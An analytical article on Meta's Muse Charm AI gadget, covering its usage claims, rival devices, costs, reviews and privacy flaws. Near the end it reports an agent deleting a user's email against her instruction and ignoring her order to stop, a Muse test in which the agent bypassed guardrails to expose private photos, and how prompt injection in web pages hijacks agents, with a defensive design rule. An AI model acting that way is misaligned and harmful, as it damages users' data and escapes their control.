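Much of Meta's case consists of claims about people's habits. Meta could check most of them with usage records or a fairly simple study.

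| Claim | Possible measurement |
|---|---|
| People use an agent often and briefly | Requests per user per day, and how long each takes to make |
| The Charm is faster than a phone | Seconds from deciding to ask until Muse is listening, with each device where people normally carry it |
| Phones distract people from the task | How often people who pick up a phone to use Muse open something else, and for how long |
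| People want an agent when they have no phone with them | Share of Charm requests made with no phone nearby |
| Voice suits handing over a task | Share of tasks that people complete without switching to the app |

Meta does not appear to have published any of these figures. Fried's report of the Connect speech includes no timings to support "by far the fastest". Timing a few dozen volunteers would be enough for a first test. A fair test would compare the Charm with the quickest way to open Muse on a phone, since regular users are likely to set up a shortcut.

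The claims about habits will take longer to check, because people tend to use a new gadget more in its first week than in its third month. Meta can count requests on its own servers, but to find out whether the Charm keeps people from getting distracted, it would need volunteers to share their phones' screen-time records.

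## The case that a phone or watch is enough

Setting up a Charm requires a phone that can run Muse, so the Charm gives its owner a second way to reach an agent they already have. Skeptics doubt that it adds enough to what the phone can do to justify $299 and another battery to charge.

M.G. Siegler, who writes the technology newsletter Spyglass, argues that everything the Charm can do is "better done elsewhere". He added that the Apple Watch looks a lot like the Charm but is slimmer and more capable. A day earlier, when the Charm reached Meta's shops, Siegler (2026) said in *Meta's 'Muse Charm' AI Device • Amazon at the "Open" AI Frontier* that it looked cute, but asked whether people would actually buy it.

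Other writers raised doubts as soon as Zuckerberg showed the device. Kashif (2026), in *Meta Muse Charm*, asked what it would do that other AI devices don't. Pero objected to the price, which Meta could fix with a discount. Siegler's objection that the Charm duplicates the phone is harder for Meta to answer, because it would still apply at a lower price.

### What the phone already does

Phone owners can use Muse's free tier without buying anything. Meta has also built Muse into Instagram and Facebook, according to MacRumors' *Meta's Muse AI Agent Comes to Apple Watch* (2026), so many people can reach it from an app they open every day. Meta's data centers do the processing whichever device is used, so there is no obvious reason a request made through the Charm should get a better answer.

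Some of the Charm's selling points are features of the Muse agent itself. Meta added live voice conversations to Muse in early November. *Your Wear OS watch can now run Meta's Muse AI agent* (Mehta, 2026) compares them to Gemini Live, Google's spoken assistant. Neither these conversations nor Muse's background work depends on the Charm.

A phone also has a much larger screen. If the Charm's 2-inch display is roughly square, its area is about 2 square inches (13 square cm). A typical 6.3-inch phone has about 15 square inches, more than seven times as much. When an answer is long, a Charm owner has to listen to the details, scroll through them in small pieces, or get out their phone.

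A phone also makes ordinary calls, runs maps and banking apps, and holds train tickets. The Charm does none of this directly. Muse can do some of it for the owner, but someone who has asked Muse to book a restaurant may still want the phone to find the way there.

The Charm's remaining advantage is its single button press, and phones can come close to matching it. Since 2023, Apple has sold iPhones with a programmable side button that can open an app the owner chooses. Suppose this shortcut reduces the time the Charm saves per request from eight seconds to three. Someone who makes 30 requests a day would then save 90 seconds a day, or about nine hours a year instead of 24, and someone who makes three would save nine seconds a day.

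### The watch as a closer rival

With a watch, the user doesn't even have to reach into a pocket. Muse arrived on the Apple Watch on 9 November, and on watches running Google's Wear OS at about the same time, about three weeks before Meta took its first orders for the Charm. Owners can type, dictate or talk to Muse, and Apple Watch owners can put a shortcut on the watch face. The mascot fills most of the screen, much as it does on the Charm.

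The watch app still needs a phone, though, according to Mehta, who describes the Wear OS version as a remote control for approving and checking on tasks. He writes that the tasks run on the phone, but Meta describes the agent as running in the cloud, so the watch app more likely relies on the phone for its connection or login. Meta hadn't made clear whether people could approve payments from the watch.

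If Meta's watch app stops working when the phone is at home, the Charm can do something the watch can't. This may be the Charm's clearest advantage, but Meta could remove it by improving the app, at least on watches with a cellular connection. Apple launched the cellular version of its cheapest current watch, the SE 3, in 2025 at $299, the same price as the Charm. The SE 3 handles calls, messages and payments in shops, although the buyer has to pay for mobile service from the start.

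### The burden of a second device

Meta advertises up to 24 hours of battery life, so owners will probably need to charge the Charm every night, along with their phone and perhaps a watch and earbuds. The Charm also saves time only if it is within reach. People quickly notice when they have left their phone behind, but they could easily leave a Charm on the bag they used yesterday.

A phone owner could instead spend the $299 on the agent itself, which would cover almost 15 months of Muse's $20 plan. For someone who already likes Muse, that may well be the better purchase.

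These arguments assume that most owners will carry their phones anyway. That seems likely because people need their phones for so many other things, but there is no usage data yet. The duplication argument is weaker for someone who wants to go for a run without a phone, or to keep social media away from the dinner table. Meta appeals to these people on its product page with the line "Leave your phone behind". They have to want Muse with them but be willing to do without nearly everything else on the phone. Many people would probably accept that for an hour, but few would for a whole day.

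### The Humane AI Pin

Skeptics also point to earlier AI devices. Tracy (2026) wrote in *Meta’s Muse Charm is a Tamagotchi for your AI* that the Charm arrived just when people might have thought "the AI hardware experiment was over". The best-known products of that experiment, the Humane AI Pin and the Rabbit R1, both went on sale in 2024.

Humane was a startup founded by two former Apple employees, Imran Chaudhri and Bethany Bongiorno. Its Pin was a small square computer that people attached to their clothes with a magnet. It had a camera, a microphone, a speaker and, instead of a screen, a laser that projected text onto the wearer's palm. Humane promised that people could make calls, send messages, translate speech and ask questions without a phone or any apps. The Pin cost $699 plus $24 a month for mobile service and AI, or $987 for the first year.

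Reviewers strongly disliked Humane's AI Pin, which couldn't set a timer at launch. David Pierce of The Verge gave it 4 out of 10 in April 2024, after finding it slow, unreliable and prone to overheating. Marques Brownlee, one of the most popular technology reviewers on YouTube, called it the worst product he had ever reviewed.

The New York Times reported that Humane had hoped to sell 100,000 Pins in the first year and had received about 10,000 orders by early April. In August 2024, The Verge reported, citing internal sales data, that customers had returned more Pins than they bought between May and August and still had only about 7,000. Humane said the report contained inaccuracies. Even if the figures were somewhat off, sales were far below the company's target.

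In February 2025, HP agreed to buy much of Humane, including its patents, for $116 million. Humane stopped selling the Pin immediately and shut down its servers ten days later, after which the device could no longer make calls, send messages or answer questions. Only people who had bought a Pin in the previous 90 days could get a refund. The software developer Michael Tsai evidently sees a connection with Meta's device, since *Muse Charm* (Tsai, 2026) lists his post about the end of the Pin as background reading.

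### The Rabbit R1

The R1 was much closer to the Charm in design. Rabbit, another startup, introduced it in January 2024 as a bright orange pocket device with a 2.88-inch touchscreen, a camera and a push-to-talk button. It cost $199 with no subscription, and owners who wanted a mobile connection supplied their own SIM card.

Rabbit's promise also resembled Meta's. The company said it had built a "large action model", an AI system that had learned to operate apps the way people do, so the owner could just ask for a taxi or a pizza. But when the R1 shipped that spring, it worked with only four outside services: Uber, DoorDash, Spotify and the image generator Midjourney. Pierce gave it 3 out of 10, and Brownlee called it "barely reviewable" because so many promised features were missing.

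Android Authority then found that the R1's interface was essentially an Android app and got it running on an ordinary Google Pixel phone. Rabbit replied that the real product depended on its customized software and cloud services. That may have been true, but a phone can use cloud services just as well, so it didn't show that customers needed the hardware.

The R1 sold far better than the Pin. Rabbit's founder, Jesse Lyu, put sales at about 100,000, but The Verge reported in September 2024 that only about 5,000 people were using it daily. Both figures came from Lyu and are unaudited, though a founder has little reason to understate use. Rabbit kept updating the R1 and released a redesigned operating system for it in September 2025.

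### Which causes of failure remain

The comparison with the Charm is informative but far from exact, as the launch terms show.

| | Humane AI Pin | Rabbit R1 | Muse Charm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $699 | $199 | $299 |
| Mobile service | $24 a month | Owner's own SIM card | 12 months included |
| Display | Laser projection on the palm | 2.88-inch touchscreen | Touchscreen of about 2 inches |
| Official phone app with the same assistant | No | No | Yes |

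Both earlier devices combined poor AI with hardware that overlapped with a phone, so their failures can't show which problem mattered more. The Charm has a much better chance if weak AI was the main cause, but better AI won't help it much if people didn't want a second device.

The AI has certainly improved since 2024, when the Pin could not have earned the praise Muse has received. *Don't Believe His Lies* (Dellinger, 2026) is scathing about Meta's record on personal data but acknowledges that Muse spent weeks near the top of the App Store and won rave reviews. Mehta reports that Android Authority found it "actually pretty useful", even on the free tier. Siegler thinks that Muse and a few rivals finally come close to the personal assistant that companies have tried to build for decades. WIRED's reviewer, however, found Muse better at surveillance than at helping.

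The people who praised Muse in September and November were using it without a Charm, which wasn't yet on sale. Their experience showed that the agent had become useful, which supports the case for the Charm, but it also showed that the agent could be useful on a phone.

A Charm owner can also attempt far more tasks than an R1 owner could at launch. The R1 depended on a handful of integrations, while Muse can open a browser and try almost any website, though some companies still block it. Slow answers may still be a problem because speed depends on the network as well as the model, and only tests of the device will show how long people wait.

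Cost is a smaller obstacle than it was for Humane. A Charm buyer pays $299 in the first year, less than a third of what a Pin buyer paid, but must then decide whether to keep paying for service. The R1 suggests that a low price is not enough. Its buyers had already paid $199 and owed no subscription, yet by Lyu's figures about 95% of them weren't using it on a typical day. They must have found it unhelpful or their phones easier to use.

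Making a device work well with people's existing messages and contacts may be harder. The Pin had its own phone number, so friends received texts from a number they didn't recognize, and conversations were split between two devices. Meta avoids the second number by leaving out ordinary calls, and Muse can work through the owner's existing email account. But many Americans get most of their messages from friends and family through Apple's iMessage. Apple doesn't open iMessage to other companies' assistants, so an iPhone owner probably can't ask the Charm to continue a conversation there.

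The Charm duplicates the phone more than Humane's and Rabbit's devices did in one respect. In 2024, people had to buy those devices to use the companies' assistants, whereas anyone curious about Muse can install the app. That protects Meta, because Muse can succeed even if the Charm fails, but it gives customers less reason to buy the Charm. Owners get some protection too. If Meta stopped supporting the Charm, they could keep using the agent, while owners of Humane's Pin lost both the device and its assistant.

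Two startups' products from the same year are a small sample, and Meta can afford to improve a weak first version for longer than Humane could. CBS News' *Ready or not, here come the AI gadgets* (2026) reports that other large companies, including Microsoft, are also developing such devices. The investment analyst Dan Ives told CBS News that more gadgets are coming because companies are spending trillions of dollars, but that doesn't explain why people who own phones will buy them.

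### The example of the Kindle

Defenders of the Charm can reply that people buy devices, such as Amazon's Kindle, that do one thing their phones can also do. The first Kindle went on sale for $399 in November 2007, a few months after the first iPhone, and sold out in under six hours. Amazon released a Kindle app for the iPhone in 2009, so customers could read the same books without buying a Kindle. Amazon has kept selling e-readers since then, although it doesn't publish sales figures.

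The Kindle shows that a dedicated device can survive competition from a free phone app. But its screen reflects light like paper, so it is comfortable to read for hours, even in bright sun, and its battery lasts for weeks, neither of which most phones can match. The Charm has the same basic parts as a phone, with a smaller screen, and people use it for seconds at a time, so any extra comfort matters much less. A Kindle also displays downloaded books without a connection, while a Charm can do very little when it can't reach Meta's data centers.

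## What the tests show and what the device costs over time

Bloomberg's Mark Gurman used a Charm for a week and published *Meta Muse Charm Review* on 1 December, the day Meta opened orders. He used it to order food, book a haircut, post an Instagram Story and handle email. He couldn't make ordinary calls or send iMessages, the audio stuttered on weak connections, and he found that the device offered little that Muse's phone and watch apps don't. *Meta's $299 Muse Charm is on sale now* (Park, 2026) quotes him calling the Charm "version zero of something bigger".

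### What a week with the Charm turned up

Gurman's tasks all required Muse to act for him rather than just give advice. It had to place an order, book him an appointment, publish something under his name and work in his email account.

The Instagram Story was probably the easiest task for Muse, because Meta owns Instagram and can give its agent direct access. It may also have been the only task that used the Charm's cameras. Park, citing CNBC and The Verge, says the front camera has 5 megapixels and the back camera has 9. A full-screen Story needs only about 2 megapixels, so either camera has enough resolution.

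Muse does the same work whichever device a request comes from, so Gurman's successful tests are mainly evidence about the agent. Most of his complaints are about the device.

The stuttering matters because the Charm relies heavily on speech. A weak signal that would only delay a web page can leave a gap in the middle of a spoken sentence. Software can reduce the gaps by collecting a second or two of audio before it starts playing, but this lengthens the silence before every answer.

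The way the Charm picks a connection could make this more common. According to GeekRadar's description of Meta's connectivity guide, the Charm uses a paired phone only when it has neither Wi-Fi nor Verizon data. If Verizon's signal is poor but still usable, the Charm might stay on it even when the owner's phone has an excellent signal from another carrier. Meta could probably fix this with a software update.

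The lack of calls and iMessages is a more lasting limit. The Verizon plan also leaves out text messages and emergency calling, so owners can't use the device to dial 911.

Gurman's comparison with the apps is the most serious problem for Meta because it is based on direct use and supports what Siegler and others had argued from the specifications. The comparison applies best to people who have their phones with them, since the watch app still needs a phone.

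### Other early trials

Cool Hunting began its own trial on 30 November, after interviewing the Charm's designers in New York, and published its article three days later. Its writers wanted to know whether the Charm could be useful without access to their data. That is a harder test than Gurman's, because Muse can't handle email without access to an account, or order food to someone's home without an address and a way to pay. It could still look up a fact, check the weather or research a purchase. If those are the only tasks left, a free chatbot on a phone can do most of them.

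The two trials are therefore useful to different buyers. Someone who has already connected their email and calendar to Muse can learn more from Gurman's week-long trial. The three-day trial is more relevant to someone wary of Meta, who needs to know how much the Charm can do with very little access, but three days is a short time to find out because people don't need an agent every hour.

Bell's test for Engadget covered only buying a Charm through Muse, and WIRED's critical review covered the agent alone.

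### How far a few short tests can go

Few tests had been published in the Charm's first week on sale, and a list of completed tasks doesn't give a success rate. Suppose Muse had attempted four tasks and completed them all. An agent with a 47% success rate would do the same about one time in 20, so by the usual 95% standard, four successes wouldn't be enough to rule out a failure rate above half.

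Showing that an agent is reliable takes many more trials. To rule out a failure rate above 5% by the same standard, a tester would need 59 successes in a row. Gurman surely made more than four requests in a week, so his experience is better evidence than this example. But the calculation also assumes that all tasks are equally hard and that the tester counts every failure, and few product reviews meet those conditions.

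Short tests are better at finding faults than at ruling them out. A short test can confirm that the Charm can't make calls and that its answers sometimes stutter, but showing that the stuttering is rare would take many smooth answers.

A week of testing can also show whether the battery lasts a day, but not how it will age. Many lithium-ion batteries keep about 80% of their capacity after 500 full charges. An owner who fully recharged the Charm every night would reach that point in about 16 months, and a battery that once lasted 24 hours would then last about 19. The loss would hardly matter to someone who charges it at bedtime anyway, but it would matter more to a heavy user whose Charm barely lasted until evening when it was new.

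Whether people will keep using the Charm is even harder to judge. Gurman had a professional reason to use it that week, which most owners won't have. Launch-week reviews of the Rabbit R1 couldn't have measured how few of its owners would still be using it months later.

### The terms of the free year

According to Meta's legal disclosures, the 12 months of free cellular service start when the owner first activates the plan, regardless of when they bought the device, and they must activate it by 31 December 2027. Meta ties the plan to one Charm and one Meta account, and speeds may slow after an unspecified amount of data each month. After the free year, "a paid plan is required to continue cellular service," according to the disclosures quoted by Park.

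To set up the Charm, the owner pairs it over Bluetooth and chooses a Wi-Fi network in the Meta AI app, then finishes in the Muse app, which holds the agent's preferences and connected services. Both apps must use the same Meta account. The owner activates cellular data separately, by opening a carrier account in the Meta AI app. Setup requires Wi-Fi even if the owner plans to use Verizon nearly all the time, so anyone who buys a Charm for a trip should set it up before leaving.

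The free year of service begins at activation, so an owner may save money by waiting. Someone who gets a Charm in December and mostly uses it at home could run it on Wi-Fi until spring, then activate the plan when they start taking walks without a phone. The terms seem to allow this. The last day to activate is December 31, 2027, which would extend the free service to the end of 2028. Someone giving a Charm as a present should let the recipient activate it, since activation starts the free year and fixes the account.

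Hale (2026) notes in *Meta's Muse Charm Goes on Sale at $299* that the plan can't move between accounts. If an owner sells the Charm after three months, the buyer apparently can't use the remaining nine free months. That should lower the resale price, and it makes an unopened Charm worth noticeably more than one somebody has tried for a week.

The slowdown threshold probably matters little for speech. Compressed speech can use as little as 32 kilobits per second, or about 240 kilobytes a minute. At that rate, ten minutes of speech with Muse every day would use about 72 megabytes a month, less than many phone owners use in a day. An hour-long meeting would add about 14 megabytes.

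Video uses far more data. At 1 megabit per second, which is modest quality, an hour of live video uses about 450 megabytes, and an hour a day adds up to 13.5 gigabytes a month. These are general figures, not measurements of the Charm, but the difference is large enough that owners who show Muse their surroundings for long stretches are the most likely to reach the threshold.

The cellular service also works only in supported areas of the United States. Abroad, the Charm needs Wi-Fi or the owner's phone to connect.

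### What still works without a plan

On 2 December, a day after orders opened, GeekRadar and Hale both reported that Meta had not published a price for the paid plan. Buyers had to decide without knowing what the Charm's main advantage over the watch app would cost from the second year on.

When Park wrote on 1 December, it was also unclear what an owner could do without a data plan. The next day, GeekRadar reported, citing Meta's help pages, that the Charm can still connect through Wi-Fi or a paired phone. An owner who doesn't pay for data after the free year can therefore still use the button, the screen and the agent.

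The end of the cellular plan matters most to owners who bought the Charm so they could leave their phone at home. Without a plan, they can do that only in places with Wi-Fi, so for them the full price is $299 plus a monthly charge that Meta has not yet announced. An owner who keeps the Charm on a desk as a button for Muse may never notice that the plan has ended.

### The cost over two years

Two years is a sensible period for comparing costs, because a one-year total would leave out the paid data altogether. If an owner activates the plan on the first day and keeps cellular service throughout, the cost before tax is:

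Total = 299 + 12p + 24s

Here *p* is the monthly price of data in the second year, and *s* is the monthly price of a Muse subscription. The total includes only 12 months of data because the first year is free, but all 24 months of a subscription.

Meta hasn't announced *p*, so any total that includes it is an estimate. The table assumes *p* is $10 a month, about what some customers pay to connect a watch.

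| How the owner uses the Charm | Device | Data in year two | Muse subscription | Two-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free tier, no cellular service after year one | $299 | $0 | $0 | $299 |
| Free tier, with cellular service | $299 | $120 | $0 | $419 |
| $20 tier, no cellular service after year one | $299 | $0 | $480 | $779 |
| $20 tier, with cellular service | $299 | $120 | $480 | $899 |

The total changes by $12 for every dollar that Meta's monthly data price differs from the one assumed here. An owner on the free tier would pay $359 if data were $5 a month and $539 if it were $20. This uncertainty is annoying for a buyer but fairly small compared with the price difference between subscriptions.

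The calculation should leave out *s* for someone who already pays for Muse, because they would spend that $480 with or without a Charm. The device adds $419 to their costs, the same as for someone on the free tier. The subscription counts only if the Charm leads the owner to take it out, perhaps because they use Muse much more or want it to phone businesses for them. If they cancel after six months, only those six months count.

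Waiting to activate the plan also lowers the two-year total. An owner who used only Wi-Fi for the first six months would pay for six months of data instead of 12, for a total of $359 on the free tier at the assumed price. One who waited a full year would pay only the $299 but would have no cellular connection during that year.

On the same assumption, the free year of data is worth roughly $120, so a buyer who uses it effectively pays about $179 for the hardware. A buyer who stays on Wi-Fi gets no benefit from the free year and pays the full $299 for the hardware.

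These totals leave out cases, straps and repairs. They also leave out the phone, which hardly any Charm owners will give up. In principle, an owner could cancel their phone's cellular service and use the Charm when away from Wi-Fi, but they would lose ordinary and emergency calls on the move.

### Compared with adding service to a watch

The closest existing price is what carriers charge to connect a smartwatch. Comcast's mobile service, Xfinity Mobile, charges $10 a month for each watch, plus taxes and fees. Other carriers set their own prices, and Meta could charge more or less for the Charm. The comparison below assumes $10 a month for each device and uses the launch price of the cellular Apple Watch SE 3.

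| Option | Hardware | Mobile service over two years | Total before tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Charm | $299 | $120 | $419 |
| New Apple Watch SE 3 with cellular | $299 | $240 | $539 |
| Cellular watch the person already owns | $0 | $240 | $240 |

The Charm costs $120 less than a new watch, which is the value of the free year. If Meta charged $20 a month in the second year, that saving would disappear, and from the third year on the two would differ only in their monthly prices. Someone who already has a cellular watch would spend $179 less by adding service to it than by buying a Charm.

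But the cheaper purchase doesn't do the same job. When the phone is at home, a cellular watch still handles calls, messages and payments, though not yet Muse. The Charm handles only Muse. A parent who wants the school to be able to call them while they're out running is better off with the watch, even if they like Muse. Someone who mainly wants to dictate errands to an agent while out has a better reason to buy the Charm.

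If Meta let its watch app connect without a phone, someone with a cellular watch and plan could use Muse on a run at no extra cost. The Charm's $419 would then buy them only a larger screen, two cameras and a dedicated button. Only buyers who already own such a watch take this risk.

### Whether the time saved is worth the money

Meta sells the Charm on speed, so the table compares its cost with the time it might save. It uses the two-year cost of $419 and the earlier assumption that the Charm saves eight seconds per request over an ordinary phone and three over a phone with a shortcut button.

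| Requests a day | Seconds saved per request | Hours saved in two years | Cost per hour saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8 | 49 | $9 |
| 30 | 3 | 18 | $23 |
| 3 | 8 | 4.9 | $86 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.8 | $230 |

The time saved could be enough to justify buying the Charm for someone who makes 30 requests a day, but someone who makes three would need another benefit, such as an hour away from social media, which is hard to value in dollars. Thousands of separate three-second savings may also be worth less than 18 free hours in a row.

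Unreliable connections could easily cancel the savings. Suppose a stuttering answer forces the owner to ask again or get out the phone, which wastes a minute. If the Charm saves three seconds per request, the owner needs 20 successful requests to make up for one failure. The owner would lose time overall if more than about one request in 20 failed on the Charm but would have worked on the phone. With eight seconds saved per request, the limit would be about one in eight. Gurman's complaint about weak connections therefore affects whether the Charm saves time at all, and it would be useful to know how often he had the problem.

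### What would settle it

A timing test should cover the whole task, from the moment a person decides to ask until Muse has finished and they have put the device away. The Charm may well save a few seconds at the start, then lose them when the owner has to read four restaurant options on a 2-inch screen. Testers should give the same people the same requests on the Charm and on a phone, in random order, and count any Charm task the person has to finish on the phone as a phone task with a delay.

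If the true difference were three seconds and individual volunteers' differences varied around it by about five seconds, about two dozen volunteers would give testers a good chance of detecting it. They should run the test once on strong Wi-Fi and again on a weak cellular signal, since the Charm could be faster on one and slower on the other.

Meta could measure continued use by reporting the share of owners who still make a request on a typical day after six months. A survey of 400 randomly chosen owners would also estimate, to within about five percentage points, the share who still use the device. Surveying people who post about their Charms online would be easier, but it would miss most of the owners who had stopped using theirs.

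Even steady use might not show that the device adds much. Someone who makes ten requests a day on the Charm and ten fewer on the phone gets no more done, but Meta's figures for the Charm would look excellent. A better test would be to lend Charms to a random half of a group of Muse users and compare how many tasks each half completes across all their devices over several months.

Owners will provide some of the best evidence when their free service ends. The first people to activate the plan will reach that point in December 2027 and will have to decide whether to pay for a connection they have used for a year. The share who pay will depend on the price, and some satisfied owners will keep using the device on Wi-Fi instead. But if very few were willing to pay even $5 a month, it would be hard to argue that people value having Muse without a phone.

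Buyers can learn about their own habits sooner. Park reports that Meta offers free returns, so a new owner can put a Muse shortcut on the phone, carry both devices until the return period ends, and note which one they reach for. The last few days are better evidence than the first few.

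## Whether people can trust it with accounts, money and recordings

Muse can do more for people when it has access to more of their lives. Gear Live's *Meta’s Muse Wants Your Inbox, Your Calendar, and a Card on File* (2026) reports that using the agent as Meta intends means giving it an inbox, a calendar, smart-home accounts and a working payment card. The Charm adds microphones and two cameras, which its owner carries around other people. The day before Zuckerberg showed the device, Reuters' *From smart glasses to AI pins* (2026) described privacy fears around the world that could slow adoption of such gadgets.

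When Muse launched, Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, called it safe, secure and private, and said users control what it can access. The National (2026) pointed out that critics have found Meta's earlier products lacking in these qualities.

### What Meta collects and how it uses it

An owner who uses every feature gives Muse their spoken requests, images from the cameras, recordings of their meetings and the contents of each connected service. Muse also saves what it learns about their preferences and logs what it has done. Meta could use all this to reconstruct much of the owner's ordinary week. Someone who connects no accounts and records no meetings shares far less, but Muse can't help them nearly as much.

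In *Meta's Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*, an October commentary from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Calli Schroeder writes that many people suspect Muse is another way for Meta to gather personal data. Schroeder also warns that the word "agent" may suggest a duty to work in the user's best interest. Lawyers and real estate agents usually owe their clients such a duty, but Muse's users have to rely on Meta's terms and general consumer law.

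The amount of data is weak evidence about Meta's motives, because any company's agent needs access to an inbox to answer email and a card to buy things. What Meta does with the data afterward is better evidence.

By default, Meta uses eligible interactions with Muse to train its AI models. Axios reports that users can switch this off. New Charm owners who object have reason to do so before connecting an inbox, because Meta probably can't remove what a finished model has already learned. Muse will still read their email when a task requires it. If eligible interactions include those emails, Meta could be training on messages from people who have never used Muse and have no setting to switch off.

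In its launch announcement, Meta (2026) promised that Muse doesn't share conversations, or the data on a user's virtual machine, with Meta's ad systems. That is stricter than the policy for its older chatbot, Meta AI, whose conversations Meta has used to personalize ads in the United States and most other countries since December 2025. Charm owners could easily confuse the two services, because they need the Meta AI app to set up the device.

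The promise also covers only what Muse itself passes on. Many online shops report their sales to Meta so that it can target ads and measure how well the ads work. Those shops could presumably report purchases Muse makes too.

Users can't check the advertising promise, but Meta would take a serious legal risk by breaking it. In 2019, the company agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, that it had deceived Facebook users about their control over their data.

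Only company policy keeps Meta's employees out of a user's virtual machine. The planned Confidential VM would be a strong answer to critics if its encryption also protects the data while the language model reads it. A model can't work on encrypted text, so Meta would have to run the model on hardware that hides the data from the people operating the machine.

The launch announcement predates the Charm and gives no retention periods, so it doesn't establish how long Meta keeps the audio of a recorded meeting. Owners should check Meta's privacy terms before recording anything sensitive. Meta's rules for its glasses suggest that the period could vary a lot. On a Canadian help page, Meta says it deletes voice recordings right after processing if the wearer has turned storage off, but may keep earlier ones for up to a year. When the glasses start recording by mistake, Meta deletes the audio within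 90 days of detecting the error, according to Engadget's *Are Ray-Ban Meta glasses a privacy risk?*. A year of meeting audio would be far more useful to a hacker than a year of routine questions to an assistant.

### The shared chats that strangers could open

In October, Meta suspended Muse's sharing feature after security researchers found private business documents on pages that anyone could open. The feature let users turn a conversation or document into a web page and send someone the link. Services that offer this usually put a long random string in each link so that outsiders can't guess it. According to Claroc, the security firm that found the flaw, Muse's links had a string long enough to resist guessing, but Meta had put it in the wrong part of the address.

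A web address begins with a hostname, which identifies the site to contact, followed by a path, which identifies the page. Before opening the page, a browser looks up the hostname in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory. Some companies collect these lookups and sell access to searchable archives of them, known as passive DNS. The lookup doesn't include the path, so a random string there would have stayed out of the archives.

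When someone shared a conversation, Muse put the link's random string and the conversation's title in the hostname. Once anyone opened the link, a passive DNS archive could record that hostname, which was all a stranger needed to open the link too. The address alone could also reveal the subject of the conversation. The simplified examples in Slashdot's *Meta Muse Exposes Users' Personal, Business Secrets When They Share Conversations* (2026) include a home-sale budget and a draft loan application.

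Claroc found more than 6,800 of these hostnames with one query of a commercial archive. Visitors could generally open the shared pages in an ordinary browser without an account, according to TechSpot's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after sensitive documents turn up in shared chats* (2026). Meta had asked search engines and AI crawlers to stay away from the pages, but this didn't stop people from opening them or keep their addresses out of DNS records.

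The researchers opened a few hundred pages, and most were unremarkable. The others included a marketing company's revenue review for its chief executive, a small-business owner's loan application and a calendar of employees' vacations. They also found a property investor's report with addresses, mortgages and income, and notes for a confidential recruiting call with an AI lab.

The 6,800 figure counts links, so it doesn't show how many sensitive documents were exposed. Claroc didn't contact the people whose pages were linked, some of whom may not have minded who saw them. It found no evidence of misuse but couldn't tell whether anyone else had discovered the links. The number of links could be higher, because a single archive captures only some of the world's DNS lookups.

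Claroc reported the flaw on 8 October through Meta's bug bounty program, which pays researchers for such reports. By 20 October, Meta had paused sharing. Muse spokesperson Tracy Clayton told The Verge that the company was reviewing the report and considering changes to how people could discover the links.

Claroc then rechecked 40 of the pages, and all of them returned errors, according to AiSeek's *Meta pauses Muse chat sharing; all 40 pages checked return errors* (2026), which described the feature as still paused on 25 October. But Meta can't erase the archives, and Radar Digital's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after privacy flaw* (2026) notes that the addresses remained in them. Strangers may still be able to find the titles of chats shared before the pause. If Meta brings the feature back, it will need to keep the old links from working again.

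The flaw didn't involve Sentinel or the separation between users' virtual machines, so it isn't evidence that either failed. But neither protects a document once a user publishes it on a badly designed page. A month earlier, Zuckerberg had said Muse was "built from the ground up for privacy and security".

Meta has had similar problems before. In 2025, many users of its AI app published chats in a public feed without realizing it. That July, a researcher disclosed that Meta had paid him $10,000 for reporting a separate bug that let anyone read private prompts and answers, according to Malwarebytes' *Meta AI chatbot bug could have allowed anyone to see private conversations* (2025).

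Meta had two more privacy problems in the summer of 2026. It suspended an internal project that tracked employees' keystrokes after the data became accessible across the company, according to NDTV's *Meta To Pause Tracking Mouse Movements, Keystrokes Of Employees*. It also withdrew an AI image feature days after launch because of a privacy backlash, according to a Reuters story carried by Euronext. Meta responded to both problems, but Charm owners need it to catch more of them before a feature ships.

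### Wrong purchases and deleted email

An agent can also do harm without leaking anything. For example, it might book a flight for the wrong Friday. Some purchases are easy to undo, but others, such as concert tickets, may be a complete loss. US rules let travelers cancel most flights without a fee within 24 hours if they book directly with the airline at least a week ahead, and Link offers free returns on eligible goods.

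Deletions also vary in how easily they can be undone. Many email services keep deleted messages for about 30 days, while a file may be gone at once. Meta doesn't say in its launch announcement whether Muse needs approval to delete something. Users can see what went wrong in Muse's activity log, but they may not be able to undo it.

The best-known case of an agent deleting a user's data involved Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, whose job is to make AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026, she described on X how OpenClaw, an open-source agent unrelated to Muse, had deleted messages from her inbox. Axios recalled the case when Muse launched and wrote that the agent had deleted files, but Yue's own account was about email.

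Yue had told OpenClaw to suggest which messages to delete or archive and to wait for her permission. The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox contained far more text than the model could handle at once, so the software condensed the earlier part of the conversation and lost her instruction to wait. The agent then began deleting messages. Yue messaged it from her phone to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the computer hosting it and shut it down.

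OpenClaw stored the limit only in the conversation, and lost it when it condensed the text. Meta's design should handle this better, because Sentinel enforces permissions separately from Muse's memory. If Yue had given Muse read-only access to her email, it couldn't have deleted anything, even if it had lost her instructions. But a user who wants help cleaning up an inbox has to allow deletions. If one of the user's policies approves deletions in advance, Muse could make much the same mistake.

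Being able to stop an agent quickly matters too. Muse runs in Meta's data centers, so its owner can't stop it by switching off a computer at home. An owner who has left their phone behind would have to stop Muse through the Charm, which may have a weak signal.

Before Muse's release, Meta employees who tested it reported serious security flaws in internal posts seen by Reuters (Paul, 2026). When one tester asked the agent to identify toys in pictures from a child's birthday party, it bypassed its guardrails and exposed a person's private iCloud photos. Another tester found Muse so useful for travel arrangements that they called it "the third participant" on their honeymoon. A few posts can't establish how common either experience was, and Meta may have fixed the flaws before launch.

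### Instructions hidden in web pages

Prompt injection is harder to prevent than an ordinary mistake, because someone is deliberately trying to cause it. A language model receives its user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text. It is trained to treat them differently, but nothing guarantees that it will. An attacker can therefore write a product review or a calendar invitation with instructions that the model follows as if they came from the user. Meta lists the possible results as stolen private data, unwanted actions and disrupted systems.

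Meta's engineers published a guideline for limiting the damage in October 2025, called the Agents Rule of Two. It concerns three abilities:

- reading content from sources the user can't trust
- reaching private data or sensitive systems
- changing something or communicating with the outside world

Under the rule, an agent should have at most two of these abilities in one session unless a person or another reliable check supervises it. For instance, an agent that reads unfamiliar websites and private email but can't send anything has no way to pass the email to an attacker.

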